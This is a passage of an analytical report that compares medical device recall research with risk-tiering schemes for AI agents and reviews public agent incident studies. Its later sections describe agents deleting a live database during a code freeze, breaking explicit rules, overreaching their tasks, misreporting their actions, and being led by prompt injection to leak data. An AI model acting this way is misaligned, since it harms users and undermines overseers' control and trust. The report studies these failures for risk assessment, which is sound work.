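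In *Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (2023), Everhart, Sen and colleagues used a text-extraction program to find the predicates (the earlier devices cited to gain clearance) of 35,176 devices cleared between 2003 and 2018. By the end of 2020, 4,007 of the devices (11.4%) had been subject to a recall in one of the FDA's two more serious grades. Devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls were 9.31 percentage points more likely to have such a recall (95% confidence interval 2.84 to 15.77) than devices whose predicates had none, a large difference relative to the 11.4% average.

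However, only 0.8% of devices, or about 280, cited predicates with that many ongoing recalls. If roughly a fifth of these devices had a recall, they accounted for 1% to 2% of all recalled devices. A rule against such predicates would single out some unusually risky devices, but nearly all recalls would still happen.

Devices with more predicates were slightly more likely to be recalled. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of predicates raised the probability of recall by 1.25 percentage points, perhaps because new combinations of older designs fail in ways that the original designs did not. Devices with older predicates had slightly fewer recalls, probably because the predicates had been in use long enough for their faults to be found.

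Kadakia and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, started with 156 cleared devices that had a most serious recall between 2017 and 2021 and looked for their predicates. They identified predicates for 127 devices, of which 56 (44.1%) had a predicate with a most serious recall of its own. That figure covers only recalled devices, so it has the same weakness as the 71% in Zuckerman's study. But the study also included a comparison group, and devices descended from recalled predicates were 6.40 times as likely to have a most serious recall as devices descended from other, similar predicates (3.59 to 11.40).

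This sixfold ratio is much larger than Everhart's estimate of slightly less than a doubling. The difference may arise partly because Kadakia and colleagues looked only at the most serious recalls. Timing may also matter. Everhart and colleagues counted recalls that were still ongoing, which a reviewer could in principle have looked up. Some of the predicates in Kadakia's study may have been recalled only after the FDA had cleared their descendants, and a flaw in a shared part could then have led to recalls of both. If so, the sixfold ratio shows that related devices fail together, but it overstates what the FDA could have known in advance.

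Kadakia and colleagues called for safeguards against problematic predicates, while Everhart's team said that regulators would have to weigh several factors first, according to MedTech Dive. The FDA's *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device* (2023), a nonbinding draft, recommends choosing predicates without design-related recalls. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* still listed the draft as "under construction".

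The FDA's criteria for Class III include whether a device sustains life and whether it is an implant. Among 31,904 cleared devices in data from Zhalechian and colleagues, 24% of those that sustain or support life had a recall, against 10% of the others. Implants had almost the same recall rate as other devices, at 9.8% against 10.5%. Craven also doesn't list implantation among the significant predictors for approved devices. Within a class, then, whether a device sustains life helps to predict recalls and whether it is an implant mostly doesn't, though surgeons have good reason to worry more about a faulty implant than a faulty scanner.

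### AI-enabled devices

The FDA's list of AI-enabled medical devices ranges from software that reads scans to heart monitors with a built-in algorithm. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 of these devices to recall records and found that 60 (6.3%) had been recalled. Some were recalled more than once, so there were 182 recalls in all. Of these, 43.4% came within a year of clearance, about double the proportion for cleared devices in general.

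After adjustment for specialty and year, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7) and 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies (2.4 to 14.6). Public companies made 53.2% of the devices but 98.7% of the recalled units. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch devices too early. Public companies probably also sell far more units of each device, which would expose more faults even if their products were no worse.

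*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices, of which 43 (4.8%) had been recalled. The paper concludes that devices with missing information about clinical studies had a higher hazard of recall. Its data support this only weakly, because the interval for that estimate includes 1, which would mean no effect.

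| Feature | Hazard ratio | 95% credible interval | Includes no effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software combined with hardware | 4.45 | 1.92 to 10.66 | No |
| Safety notice in Europe, no US problem report | 4.28 | 1.01 to 13.10 | No |
| Reported problem with how people used it | 3.33 | 0.97 to 10.71 | Yes |
| Problem reports with too little information | 3.09 | 0.90 to 12.87 | Yes |
| Not eligible for third-party review | 1.67 | 0.86 to 5.05 | Yes |
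| Radiology device | 1.52 | 0.84 to 5.20 | Yes |
| Missing information on clinical studies | 1.39 | 0.84 to 3.52 | Yes |

Ren and colleagues report an association whenever their model gives at least an 80% probability that the hazard ratio lies on one side of 1. For a 95% interval to exclude 1, that probability must be 97.5%. Only two of the eleven associations they report would meet that stricter standard.

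One of the two remaining predictors, a European safety notice, is nearly circular. The notice is a manufacturer's announcement that it is correcting a problem with a device, and a US recall is often the same correction. A reviewer could use the other predictor, whether a device combines software with hardware, before the device is sold. Of these combined devices, 12.1% had a recall, compared with 2.1% of standalone software. Much of the recall risk of AI-enabled devices may therefore have little to do with AI.

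The evidence that devices with clinical studies are recalled less often is stronger than it appears from the 1.39 estimate alone. Before adjustment, 7.8% of devices without a clinical study had a recall, against 2.6% of devices with one. The model of Ren and colleagues adjusts for more than 30 features and starts from the assumption that most of them have little effect, which pulls weak estimates towards 1. This is sensible with only 43 recalled devices, but it can hide a real effect. Lee's stronger result does not independently confirm the link, because both teams used the same FDA list.

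In *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied a different outcome, the time until someone first reported a problem with a device. They used a language model, GPT-4.1, to extract features from the FDA's summaries of about 1,200 AI-enabled devices. The hazard of a first report was 0.43 times as high for devices with clinical testing (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.75), 6.49 times as high for devices with a recalled predicate (3.4 to 12), and 2.54 times as high for devices with a hardware change (1.6 to 4.1). The estimate for a software or algorithm change was 1.52, but its interval included no effect (0.86 to 2.70). Li and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. The language model agreed with human readers about 80% of the time, and a product line that many hospitals use will attract more reports for both the predicate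 and the devices descended from it.

### How well models predict recalls

Zhalechian and colleagues combined many of these features in a statistical model that uses only information available when a firm applies for clearance. They trained it on 70% of their cleared devices and tested it on the rest. A common measure of such a model is the area under the curve, or AUC:

AUC = probability that a randomly chosen device with a recall has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen device without one

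Their model scored 0.76, or 0.78 for the most serious recalls, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Plain logistic regression also scored 0.76, so the limit probably comes from the information firms submit, not the choice of algorithm.

A score with an AUC of 0.76 is useful but not very accurate. In these data, 10.3% of devices have a recall. If the scores of devices with and without a recall follow two bell curves of equal width, the tenth of devices with the highest scores would include about a third of those recalled. If that tenth were the top risk tier, about a third of its devices would have a recall, more than four times the rate among the rest, but the tier would miss about two-thirds of the recalled devices.

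The model might perform worse in practice, because Zhalechian and colleagues divided their devices at random. It could learn from devices cleared in the same years as those in the test, and probably from closely related devices, while a regulator would have to predict the recalls of future devices from past ones. The scores may also partly reflect scrutiny. One strong predictor was whether the manufacturer was American, and they suspect that more frequent inspections and a greater risk of lawsuits explain this.

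Two other models scored better, but in weaker tests. *A Machine Learning Algorithm to Predict Medical Device Recall* (Slivinskis, Maluli and Broder, 2024) describes a model that uses Google searches and medical articles to predict recalls a year ahead. The model caught 75% of the recalled devices in its test and raised no false alarms. But the test covered only 100 devices, which the researchers had chosen so that a fifth had a recall. With so few devices, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 5%. If 1% of devices were heading for a recall, that rate would produce about 50 false alarms per 1,000 devices, compared with seven or eight correct warnings.

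In *PROACTIVE-AI*, Grasel, Gorre and El Naqa (2026) report an AUC of 0.961 for predicting recalls of AI-enabled devices. Their records of recalled and other devices came from datasets with different structures. They used a language model to fill the gaps, mostly in the records of recalled devices, so the classifier may have learned to recognise which records had been filled in.

### Analogies for AI agents

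The device findings suggest three hypotheses about agents. They are analogies, and nobody seems to have tested them on agents.

The evidence on predicates suggests recording what each agent is built from. The office manager's assistant consists of a language model, a mail connector and a set of instructions that someone may have copied from an older agent. If that older agent sent confidential files to the wrong people, other agents copied from it may share the flaw, and only a record of their origins would show which ones they are. The hypothesis is that agents that share a part with an agent that has caused harm will have a higher harm rate than others in their tier. This analogy has the strongest support of the three, since the studies by Everhart, Kadakia and Li agree. Recording a part would be of little use if every agent shares it. For example, if a company runs all its agents on one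 language model, knowing the model doesn't help anyone identify the riskier agents.

The supplement study bears on whether to reassess agents after changes. If agents follow the same pattern, harm will become more frequent after a change to an agent's model, tools or instructions, even a change that looked minor. The device evidence for this is weaker because heavy use could explain both the changes and the recalls. Agents would be easier to study, because logs can record the date of every change and incident, and a company could update a randomly chosen half of its agents and compare the two halves for a few weeks.

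The case for monitoring how people use an agent rests on the least certain numbers. Ren's estimate for usage problems was high, but its interval just included no effect, and some of the problem reports may have come after the recalls. The timing of recalls among approved devices is better evidence because it shows how often faults emerge only after the trials. If the office manager's assistant got a low tier for scheduling meetings and she now lets it answer customers' complaints, its tier is based on an outdated purpose, even though the software hasn't changed. A company could test whether this matters by comparing each agent's logs with its stated purpose and checking whether the agents whose use differs most from it cause more harm.

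## How tiering schemes for AI agents calculate a tier

Under the published rules for tiering AI agents, someone judges what an agent can do or what it is for, and a rule converts that judgement into a tier. The rules mostly leave out the agent's ancestry, past changes and incidents. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* bases the tier on the agent's worst score. *Recursive Governance*, a proposal for financial institutions, uses a weighted sum, and the EU's AI Act uses the agent's purpose. Each rule can put the office manager's mail assistant in a different tier, and none of the three comes with evidence that its tiers predict harm.

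### ARC: the worst score decides

Under ARC, an assessor rates an agent from 1 to 3 on each of twelve dimensions. The table lists the criteria for a 3 and plausible scores for the office manager's assistant, assuming it can send mail to anyone.

| Dimension | What scores a 3 | Mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | No real-time oversight | 2 |
| Decision scope | Decisions for the whole organisation | 1 |
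| Temporal coupling | Continuous feedback loops without a human | 2 |
| Action authority | Full power to execute transactions | 2 |
| System reach | Third-party or cross-domain systems | 2 |
| Blast radius | The whole organisation or the public | 2 |
| Persistence | Long-term memory | 2 |
| Reversibility | Irreversible or cascading actions | 2 |
| Control authority | Directing fleets of other agents | 1 |
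| Data sensitivity | Regulated data or the most valuable secrets | 2 |
| Aggregation risk | Combining information across sessions, or inferring more from it | 2 |
| Data egress paths | Several tools or outside channels through which data can leave | 3 |

The assessor also picks one of five autonomy levels, from L1, where the user directs every action, to L5, where the user can only watch. The tier then follows from three conditions:

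- An agent is in the top tier if any dimension scores 3 or its autonomy level is L5.
- It is in the middle tier if its highest score is 2 or its average score is at least 1.5.
- It is in the bottom tier if every dimension scores 1 and the average is below 1.5.

The mail assistant is in the top tier because it can send data outside the firm. If the firm blocked mail to other organisations, the assistant's score for this ability would fall to 2 and it would move to the middle tier. It could not reach the bottom tier, because it reads confidential mail.

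Under ARC's published rule, an agent's tier is in effect its highest score, with autonomy level L5 counting as a 3. The average score never changes the result. If every score is 1, the average is 1, which is below the 1.5 threshold. An average of 1.5 or more requires at least one score above 1, and that score already puts the agent in the middle or top tier. Liu and colleagues, who designed ARC, write that averaging helps to separate the middle tier from the bottom one, but under their rule it can't. They also let autonomy levels L3 and L4 lift an agent that is "borderline" between those tiers, although no agent can be borderline under the rule.

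The published tier rule also does not use several other parts of the assessment. Assessors fill in a checklist of how "agentic" the system is and another of extra risk factors, such as processing payments or making credit decisions. For coding assistants, the rule also leaves out 20 risk factors that Liu and colleagues based on disclosed incidents, which are the closest ARC comes to using evidence of harm.

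The argument for using the worst score is that an average can hide a serious danger. Liu and colleagues give the example of a decision support system that handles clinical or financial records. Its average score of 1.42 looks harmless, but it scores 3 for data sensitivity, so it goes in the top tier. This seems right, because the system's lack of long-term memory and of power over other agents does not protect a patient's records.

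The cost is crowding. An agent has twelve chances to score a 3 and needs only one. If each dimension independently has a probability *p* of scoring 3, then:

share of agents in the top tier = 1 − (1 − *p*)^12

| Chance of a 3 on each dimension | Share of agents in the top tier |
|---|---|
| 1% | 11% |
| 5% | 46% |
| 10% | 72% |
| 20% | 93% |

To keep the top tier to a tenth of all agents, each dimension could give a 3 to only about one agent in 114.

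Real scores are not independent. An agent that reaches many systems probably also has more ways to leak data, and when high scores cluster in the same agents, the top tier shrinks. In the extreme case, the same tenth of agents scores 3 on everything and the top tier holds only that 10%. Liu and colleagues scored a typical profile for each of seven types of agent, and 11 of the 84 scores (13%) are 3s. If scores were independent, that rate would put 81% of agents in the top tier. Clustering reduces this to four of the seven profiles (57%), which is still most of them. The other three are in the middle tier. None is in the bottom tier, which few office agents would qualify for because it requires no memory, no confidential data and human approval of every action.

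A top tier that contains most agents doesn't help a company decide which ones to scrutinize most. ARC's controls for that tier include third-party validation, continuous monitoring, regulatory reporting and possibly board approval. A company with 1,000 agents could hardly do all this for the 720 in the top tier, so it would probably weaken the controls.

Liu and colleagues consider the objection that their rule is too restrictive. They mention ambient voice technology, which hospitals in Britain's National Health Service introduced despite its high-risk features and which now makes clinicians much more efficient. They answer that flagging a risk early gives developers time to build guardrails, so the product lasts longer. That may be true of a single product, but it doesn't address crowding, because when most of a company's agents are flagged, nobody has a reason to look at one before another.

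The rule could instead require two scores of 3. If agents have a 10% chance of scoring 3 on each dimension, this would cut the top tier from 72% of agents to 34%, and requiring three would cut it to 11%. But either change would exclude an agent whose only 3 is for regulated data, which is the kind of agent Liu and colleagues want to catch. A smaller change would be to keep the rule and use the average to rank agents within the top tier. The four profiles in that tier have total scores from 17 to 28, and the present rule does not distinguish between them.

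Two of the paper's own examples suggest that the ratings are also unreliable. The paper describes transaction agents as executing purchases and payments, yet gives them a 1 for action authority, the score for agents that only read or advise. Under the rubric, full power to execute transactions scores 3, so a stricter assessor would move these agents from the middle tier to the top. The paper also rates a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. One table lists the bottom tier as the expected result for this tool, but its scores put it in the middle tier because it remembers the session and sees confidential code.

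Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is subjective, and a worst-score rule magnifies the effect of this subjectivity. If assessors wrongly gave a 3 in 2% of their ratings, about 22% of the agents that belong in lower tiers would end up in the top tier.

The seven profiles illustrate typical deployments and are not assessments of real systems. The paper doesn't report whether two assessors would agree on an agent's scores, or whether agents in the top tier have had more incidents.

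### Recursive Governance: a weighted sum decides

Banks already sort their statistical models into tiers, but Liu and colleagues note that the US guidance on this explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI. In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj propose calculating an agent's score from three inputs.

Impact, *I*, runs from 1 to 10 and measures the greatest harm that a wrong or manipulated output could cause. An agent scores 1 if it only looks up information, 5 if its recommendations go to a person with consequential authority, and 10 if it writes directly to a trading system without confirmation.

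Autonomy, *A*, runs from 1 to 5. At 1, a person approves every action. At 4, a person reviews only exceptions, and at 5, nobody reviews individual actions.

The tool score, *T*, is a sum of points for each tool the agent has, up to a cap of 20.

| Type of tool | Points per tool |
|---|---|
| Reads internal data | 0.5 |
| Reads external data | 1 |
| Makes reversible changes, such as drafts | 2.5 |
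| Makes irreversible changes, such as wire transfers | 5 |

The risk score combines all three:

*R* = 0.6 × *I* × *A* + 0.4 × *T*

The maximum score is 38. An agent that scores 28.5 or more (75% of the maximum) is in the top tier, and the middle tier starts at 15.2 (40%).

Narayanan and Nagaraj capped the tool score to stop long lists of harmless tools from dominating the result. Their example is an agent that indexes a company's logs and documents, with an impact of 2, an autonomy of 1 and 60 read-only tools. Simply adding the tool points to impact times autonomy would give it a score of 32, which they say would wrongly rank it near the top tier. With the cap and the weights, it scores 9.2 and stays in the bottom tier.

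They also claim to prove that "tool breadth alone can never lift an agent's tier", because tools contribute at most 0.4 × 20 = 8 points and the middle tier requires 15.2. This shows only that tools can't lift an agent with almost no points from anything else. Most agents do have other points, and the tool points are added to them.

An agent with an impact of 5 and an autonomy of 4 has 12 points before its tools are counted. It needs another 3.2 points to leave the bottom tier, which requires a tool score of 8. Sixteen read-only internal dashboards would be enough. An agent with an impact of 9 and an autonomy of 5 has 27 points before tools, and eight such dashboards would raise it to 28.6 and into the top tier.

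Under the formula, an agent whose impact times its autonomy is below 12 stays in the bottom tier whatever its tool score. The tier depends on the tool score in 22 of the 50 possible combinations of impact and autonomy. The paper's sample inventory has 17 invented agents, ten of them above the bottom tier. Seven of those ten would drop a tier if their tool scores were zero.

Adding tools can inflate the score, although the paper describes it as "provably immune to tool-count inflation". Giving tools this much weight may well be sensible, since an agent with more tools can presumably do more damage.

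In the tool score, having more tools can also make up for lower severity, so ten internal dashboards count as much as one tool for wire transfers. The log indexer therefore has the highest tool score in the inventory (20), above the agent that executes trades (13). Counting only an agent's most severe tool would fix this, and would make the claim about breadth true by definition.

Crowding is much less likely here than under ARC. Only six of the 50 combinations of impact and autonomy can reach the top tier, and all six have an autonomy of 4 or 5. An agent whose logs a person reviews every day can't reach the top tier, whatever it does. If a person approves every action, even an agent with an impact of 10 stays in the bottom tier regardless of its tools, which gives human approval a lot of credit for reducing risk.

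For the mail assistant, an impact of 5 and an autonomy of 4 seem reasonable assumptions. Reading mail and reading files add 0.5 points each to the tool score, and editing files adds 2.5. Sending mail should add 5, because nobody can reliably take back a sent message. The tool score is then 8.5 and *R* is 15.4, just inside the middle tier. If the assessor treated sending as reversible, the tool score would be 6 and *R* would be 14.4, in the bottom tier. The tool score also depends on how the software is packaged. A mail connector that offers "send", "reply" and "forward" as three separate tools would add 15 points instead of 5, with no change in what the assistant can do.

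A one-point disagreement about impact makes an even bigger difference. With autonomy held at 4, the tool score needed to leave the bottom tier is:

| Impact | Points before tools | Tool score needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.2 | 20 |
| 4 | 9.6 | 14 |
| 5 | 12.0 | 8 |
| 6 | 14.4 | 2 |
| 7 | 16.8 | 0 |

Each point of impact counts as much as six points of tool score, which is more than a tool for wire transfers scores. The business unit that owns the agent assigns the impact score, and the chief risk officer or a delegate countersigns it.

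The weights of 0.6 and 0.4, by contrast, don't affect when the mail assistant reaches the middle tier. Its impact times autonomy is 20, which is 40% of the maximum of 50. The cutoff for the middle tier is also 40% of the maximum total, so the assistant reaches it when its tool score is 8, which is 40% of the maximum tool score, whatever the weights are.

An agent's tier determines which tests it has to pass. Top-tier agents must undergo prompt injection tests. Bottom-tier agents need only a check on the overall distribution of their outputs, which one malicious email among thousands of ordinary ones would barely change. A mail assistant in the bottom tier could therefore be deployed without a prompt injection test, even though much of its job is reading messages from strangers.

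Narayanan and Nagaraj's simulation can't show whether agents with higher scores cause more harm, because nothing in it causes harm. They made one top-tier agent in the invented inventory fail and checked that their system blocked the six agents that depended on it, which its design guaranteed. They also tested a monitor for changes in agents' reasoning, using synthetic data in place of a real language model. They say that a real implementation should calibrate the cap of 20 against operational data.

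### The AI Act: the purpose decides

Under the AI Act, a mail assistant is high-risk only if its purpose is listed in Annex III, because it isn't a regulated product such as a medical device. The annex lists certain uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The assistant's tools and autonomy don't determine its tier.

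The European Commission calls the list exhaustive in its draft guidelines. If a system's purpose includes none of the listed uses, the system can't be high-risk under the annex, and adding a human reviewer to a system with a listed use doesn't by itself take it out of the tier. (The Act does exempt some systems with listed uses, mainly those that do minor or preparatory tasks.)

Under the Act, a system that scores the creditworthiness of individuals is high-risk, but one that scores companies from their balance sheets is not, even if both run on the same software with the same permissions. This distinction follows from the Act's aim of protecting people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

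The provider states the purpose in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. An assistant sold for sorting mail and answering routine messages has no listed purpose, so it is not high-risk, even if it can write to every customer and read the firm's bank password. If the office manager starts using it to rank job applicants, it becomes high-risk without any change to its software, because recruitment is on the list. A firm that changes a system's purpose in this way can take on the legal duties of a provider.

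General-purpose assistants are harder to assign to a tier. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) says companies regularly ask whether tools such as Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT are automatically high-risk. It answers that the user decides what such a tool is for, so a user who chooses a high-risk use may take on the provider's duties.

The draft guidelines put more of the burden of ruling out high-risk uses on the provider. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's purpose, and the system would be high-risk. An exclusion in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising promoted those uses. Many general office assistants could therefore end up in the high-risk tier because of how companies market them. The EU's high-risk tier could then become crowded as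 well, though providers could leave it by describing their systems more narrowly.

The draft also treats several agents as one high-risk system if they jointly serve a listed purpose through linked actions. An agent that collects CVs, another that summarises them and a third that ranks the candidates would therefore receive a single assessment.

None of these rules apply yet. In May 2026, EU lawmakers adopted a regulation that postponed the rules for listed uses from 2 August 2026 to December 2027, and those for regulated products from 2 August 2027 to August 2028. One reason was a shortage of technical standards, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared.

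The guidelines are also late. The law, as shown on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, set a deadline of 2 February 2026. The Commission published its draft on 19 May and, according to its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, accepted comments until 23 July. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

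The Commission wrote the draft after consulting stakeholders and taking advice from member states. Their input may have made the categories clearer, but it doesn't test whether listed uses cause more harm than unlisted ones. The Act's own data can't yet be used to test this because the duties for high-risk systems have not begun.

The Act's list of high-risk uses can be updated in light of experience, because the Commission must review it every year and can add to it without new legislation, subject to conditions. But the Act requires serious incidents to be reported only for high-risk systems, so the reviewers will hear less about uses that might need adding than about those already on the list.

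### Three versions of one assistant

The table shows how the effect of small changes to the assistant differs between the rules. It assumes an impact score of 5 and an autonomy score of 4 throughout, and that only sending data outside the firm scores a 3 under ARC.

| What the assistant does | ARC | Weighted score | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads mail and files, drafts replies | Middle tier | Bottom tier (13.4) | Not high-risk |
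| Reads mail and files, edits files, sends mail to anyone | Top tier | Middle tier (15.4) | Not high-risk |
| Reads mail and files, drafts a ranking of job applicants | Middle tier | Bottom tier (13.4) | High-risk |

The version that drafts replies and the version that ranks applicants have the same tools, so the two schemes that score capabilities give them the same tier. Only the AI Act puts them in different tiers. Letting the assistant edit files and send mail raises its tier under both scoring schemes but does not change it under the Act.

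Some of these results depend on generous assumptions. The drafting assistant probably deserves a lower autonomy score, since the office manager sends the replies herself, but this would not change its tier because it is already in the bottom tier of the weighted scheme. ARC's results are less stable. If an assessor counts personal data as regulated data, all three versions go in the top tier, because any office mailbox contains personal data. The same happens if the assessor decides that leaving routine actions unreviewed amounts to "no real-time oversight".

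The schemes cover different harms, so their disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that any of them is wrong. The AI Act covers harms such as an applicant losing a job to an unfair ranking. Narayanan and Nagaraj address financial and operational losses to a bank, and ARC covers a broad mixture of technical and organisational risks. An organisation that used only one of these schemes to measure danger would measure only the harms that scheme covers. It could instead calculate all three tiers for each of its agents, which would take little extra work, and later check which best matched the incidents it recorded.

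An assistant that can send mail only within the firm could still enable the fraud described earlier, in which a criminal emails new bank details for a supplier. It needs only to read the message, update the supplier file and tell the accounts clerk, who would then pay the criminal. None of the three rules would put this assistant in the top tier. It has no listed purpose under the AI Act, its weighted score is still 15.4, and under ARC its highest score is 2, even on the dimension that covers chains of actions.

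## What recorded agent incidents show about tiers

Public incident records include only agents that went wrong, so they can't show whether agents in higher tiers cause harm more often. They are more useful for learning how agents cause harm. Much of that harm comes from ordinary features of an agent's surroundings, such as a test database that is also the live one, and the published tiering rules don't cover those features.

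### Realized harm by level of autonomy

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of events involving AI agents that became public between 2022 and September 2026. The team searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates, of which 115 were duplicates. Each record needed a retrievable source and a quotation from it that supported the record. One person labelled the records and a second checked those labels, so nobody knows how often two people working separately would agree. The team's employer sells security products for agents, which the paper discloses as a conflict of interest.

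The registry separates realized harm, which a real party suffered, from demonstrations that harm was possible. In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a user's live database, which counts as realized harm. A month earlier, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. That counts as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer.

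In 336 of the records, a generative AI system took the action itself. Harm occurred in 81 of these (24%), and the share rises with autonomy. It is 8% for both assistants and systems that need a person's approval for consequential actions, 24% for semi-autonomous systems and 54% for fully autonomous ones.

These percentages are weaker evidence for tiers based on autonomy than they seem, because each is a share of records and so depends partly on how many demonstrations researchers published about that kind of system. Of the registry's 83 records about assistants, 76 are security flaws or research demonstrations, which almost never involve realized harm. Splitting the records by how the event became public shows how large this effect is.

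| Type of record | Assistant | Approval-gated | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks in the wild and failures without an attacker | 6 of 7 | 2 of 2 | 40 of 52 | 30 of 33 |
| Disclosed flaws and research demonstrations | 1 of 76 | 0 of 23 | 0 of 117 | 2 of 26 |
| All records with realized harm | 7 of 83 (8%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | 40 of 169 (24%) | 32 of 59 (54%) |

The steep rise disappears within each type of record. The mix of record types changes with autonomy, with attacks and failures making up 8% of the records about assistants and 56% of those about fully autonomous systems. If researchers published another 76 demonstrations against assistants, the share for assistants would fall to about 4%, although assistants would be no safer. When Kumar and colleagues used the full catalogue and gave all four groups the same mix of record types, the shares were 42%, 41%,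 34% and 45%.

Those adjusted figures don't show that autonomy is harmless, either. If fully autonomous agents do cause more harm, they will generate more records of attacks and failures, and holding the mix constant will hide the real effect along with the false one. Kumar and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion about autonomy. They point out that the registry has neither a count of deployed agents nor a comparable group of agents that caused no trouble.

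The early recall studies had a similar problem because they counted only recalled devices. Dubin and colleagues could fix it because the FDA publishes a list of every device it clears or approves, but nobody keeps such a list of agents. The FDA also records recalls systematically, whereas the registry depends on what people choose to publish. One security research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, none involving realized harm. Excluding them raises the share of records with realized harm from 24% to 31%.

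The autonomy labels also differ from tiers because they are assigned after an incident rather than before it. Kumar and colleagues labelled each system by the most independent action it took during the event, whatever its maker advertised. Replit's agent counts as semi-autonomous because it ran several consequential commands without approval for each one, within a task from its user. Suppose an agent is meant to ask before deleting anything but fails to ask. An assessor would have called it approval-gated beforehand, but its registry label could be semi-autonomous because of the behaviour that caused the harm.

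The registry also lacks the information needed to tell which tier most of these agents belonged in. The agent's access to tools is unknown in all 487 records, and too few sources describe its authority or whether its actions were reversible.

### Rebuilding incidents to test their causes

In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) present ROGUE-AI, a method that rebuilds incidents to test what caused them. They collected 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026 and checked them against more detailed sources. They corrected 76 and found that the sources contradicted two. According to one headline, an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. In 199 of the verified incidents, an action that the agent chose had caused the harm or achieved an attacker's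 goal, and these were eligible for replication.

For each replication, the team builds two offline versions of the agent's environment. One contains the hazard identified in the report as the cause. The other, called the matched control, is meant to be the same except that it lacks that hazard. Language models do most of the searching, building and reviewing, but ordinary code checks the files, payments or sent mail afterwards to determine whether harm occurred. This check matters because agents often misreport what they have done.

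In the Replit incident, an agent working for SaaStr deleted the live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. The user had told it many times to change nothing without permission. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion. The report attributes the deletion to development work and the live site sharing one database.

In the replication, a user asks an agent to fix a broken search function in a demo application. The project's instructions declare a code freeze, and its documentation mentions that the tests use the live database. The test program starts by recreating a table of executives, so an agent that runs the tests to check its fix wipes 1,206 live records. Agents did this in about half of the sessions with this setup and in none of the 15 control sessions, where the tests used a temporary database.

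The average combines very different results from different models. Agents built on GPT-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model, deleted nothing in 66 sessions, while those built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 deleted something in one session out of three. Most of the deletions must have come from other models. When the team ran the same task in two commercial products, Codex CLI and Claude Code, both asked for permission and neither deleted anything, though each was tried only three times.

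Wang and colleagues built 108 replications of 96 incidents and ran five current models on them. Depending on the model, agents caused harm in 18% to 33% of the runs with the hazard and in at most 1% of the control runs. This is strong evidence that the hazards cause the harm, at least in these simulations. Wang and colleagues report reproducing the harm in 89% of the replications, but that figure includes later attempts with older models or revised setups. In the main runs, the five current models caused harm in 57 of the 108 replications (53%).

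None of these percentages is a harm rate in ordinary use, because every incident run contained a hazard that had already appeared in a reported incident. An agent's real harm rate also depends on how often it meets such hazards:

harm per task = share of tasks with a hazard × chance of harm when there is one

If one task in 1,000 contained a hazard and agents caused harm in a quarter of those tasks, they would cause harm in one task in 4,000. Wang and colleagues measured how often agents cause harm when a task contains a hazard, but nobody appears to have measured how often tasks contain one.

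The two Replit setups used the same model, task and tools, so an assessor who went by those would have put both in the same tier. One setup led to deletions in about half of its sessions and the other in none. Across all the replications, Wang and colleagues found that differences between replications explained 75% of the variation in harm, while differences between models explained 2%. They deliberately chose varied incidents, so agents within one company may differ less. Still, a form that describes only the agent will probably miss much of the variation, because the danger depends partly on what the agent is connected to.

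### What caused the real harm

Agent incidents that caused harm in the wild usually involved no adversary, unlike the attacks that researchers demonstrated. Of the 199 eligible incidents, 89 were attacks that researchers demonstrated on commercial products, and 88 of those involved an adversary. Another 72 incidents caused harm in the wild. Of these, 62 involved no adversary and only two were prompt injections.

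The choice of denominator therefore changes which cause looks most important. Among all 199 incidents, the leading cause was an agent following instructions from an untrusted source such as a web page or email, with 82 incidents (41%). Among the 72 with real-world harm, the leading causes were these:

| Cause | Incidents, out of 72 | Would a form like ARC's record it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong target: the agent acted on the wrong database, file, recipient or amount | 23 | Partly. It covers what the agent can reach, but not whether test and live systems are separate |
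| Unchecked authority: the agent took a high-impact step that a person would normally have had to confirm | 21 | Mostly. It covers human oversight and the power to act |
| Goal overreach: the agent went beyond its task to achieve its goal | 10 | No. This appears only in use |
| Instruction disregard: the agent broke an explicit rule | 7 | No. The form might even record the rule as a safeguard |

The other 11 incidents had other causes. So a form would have recorded the main cause fairly directly in 21 of the 72 incidents (29%) and partly in another 23. It would not necessarily have predicted those incidents, since many agents with unchecked authority presumably never cause harm.

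The counts are also approximate. Language models assigned the causes from summaries of the reports. When another model relabelled the 72 incidents without seeing the first labels, it chose the same cause for 55. The labelling guide allowed "unchecked authority" only when no other cause fitted, so a missing check may have contributed to more than 21 incidents.

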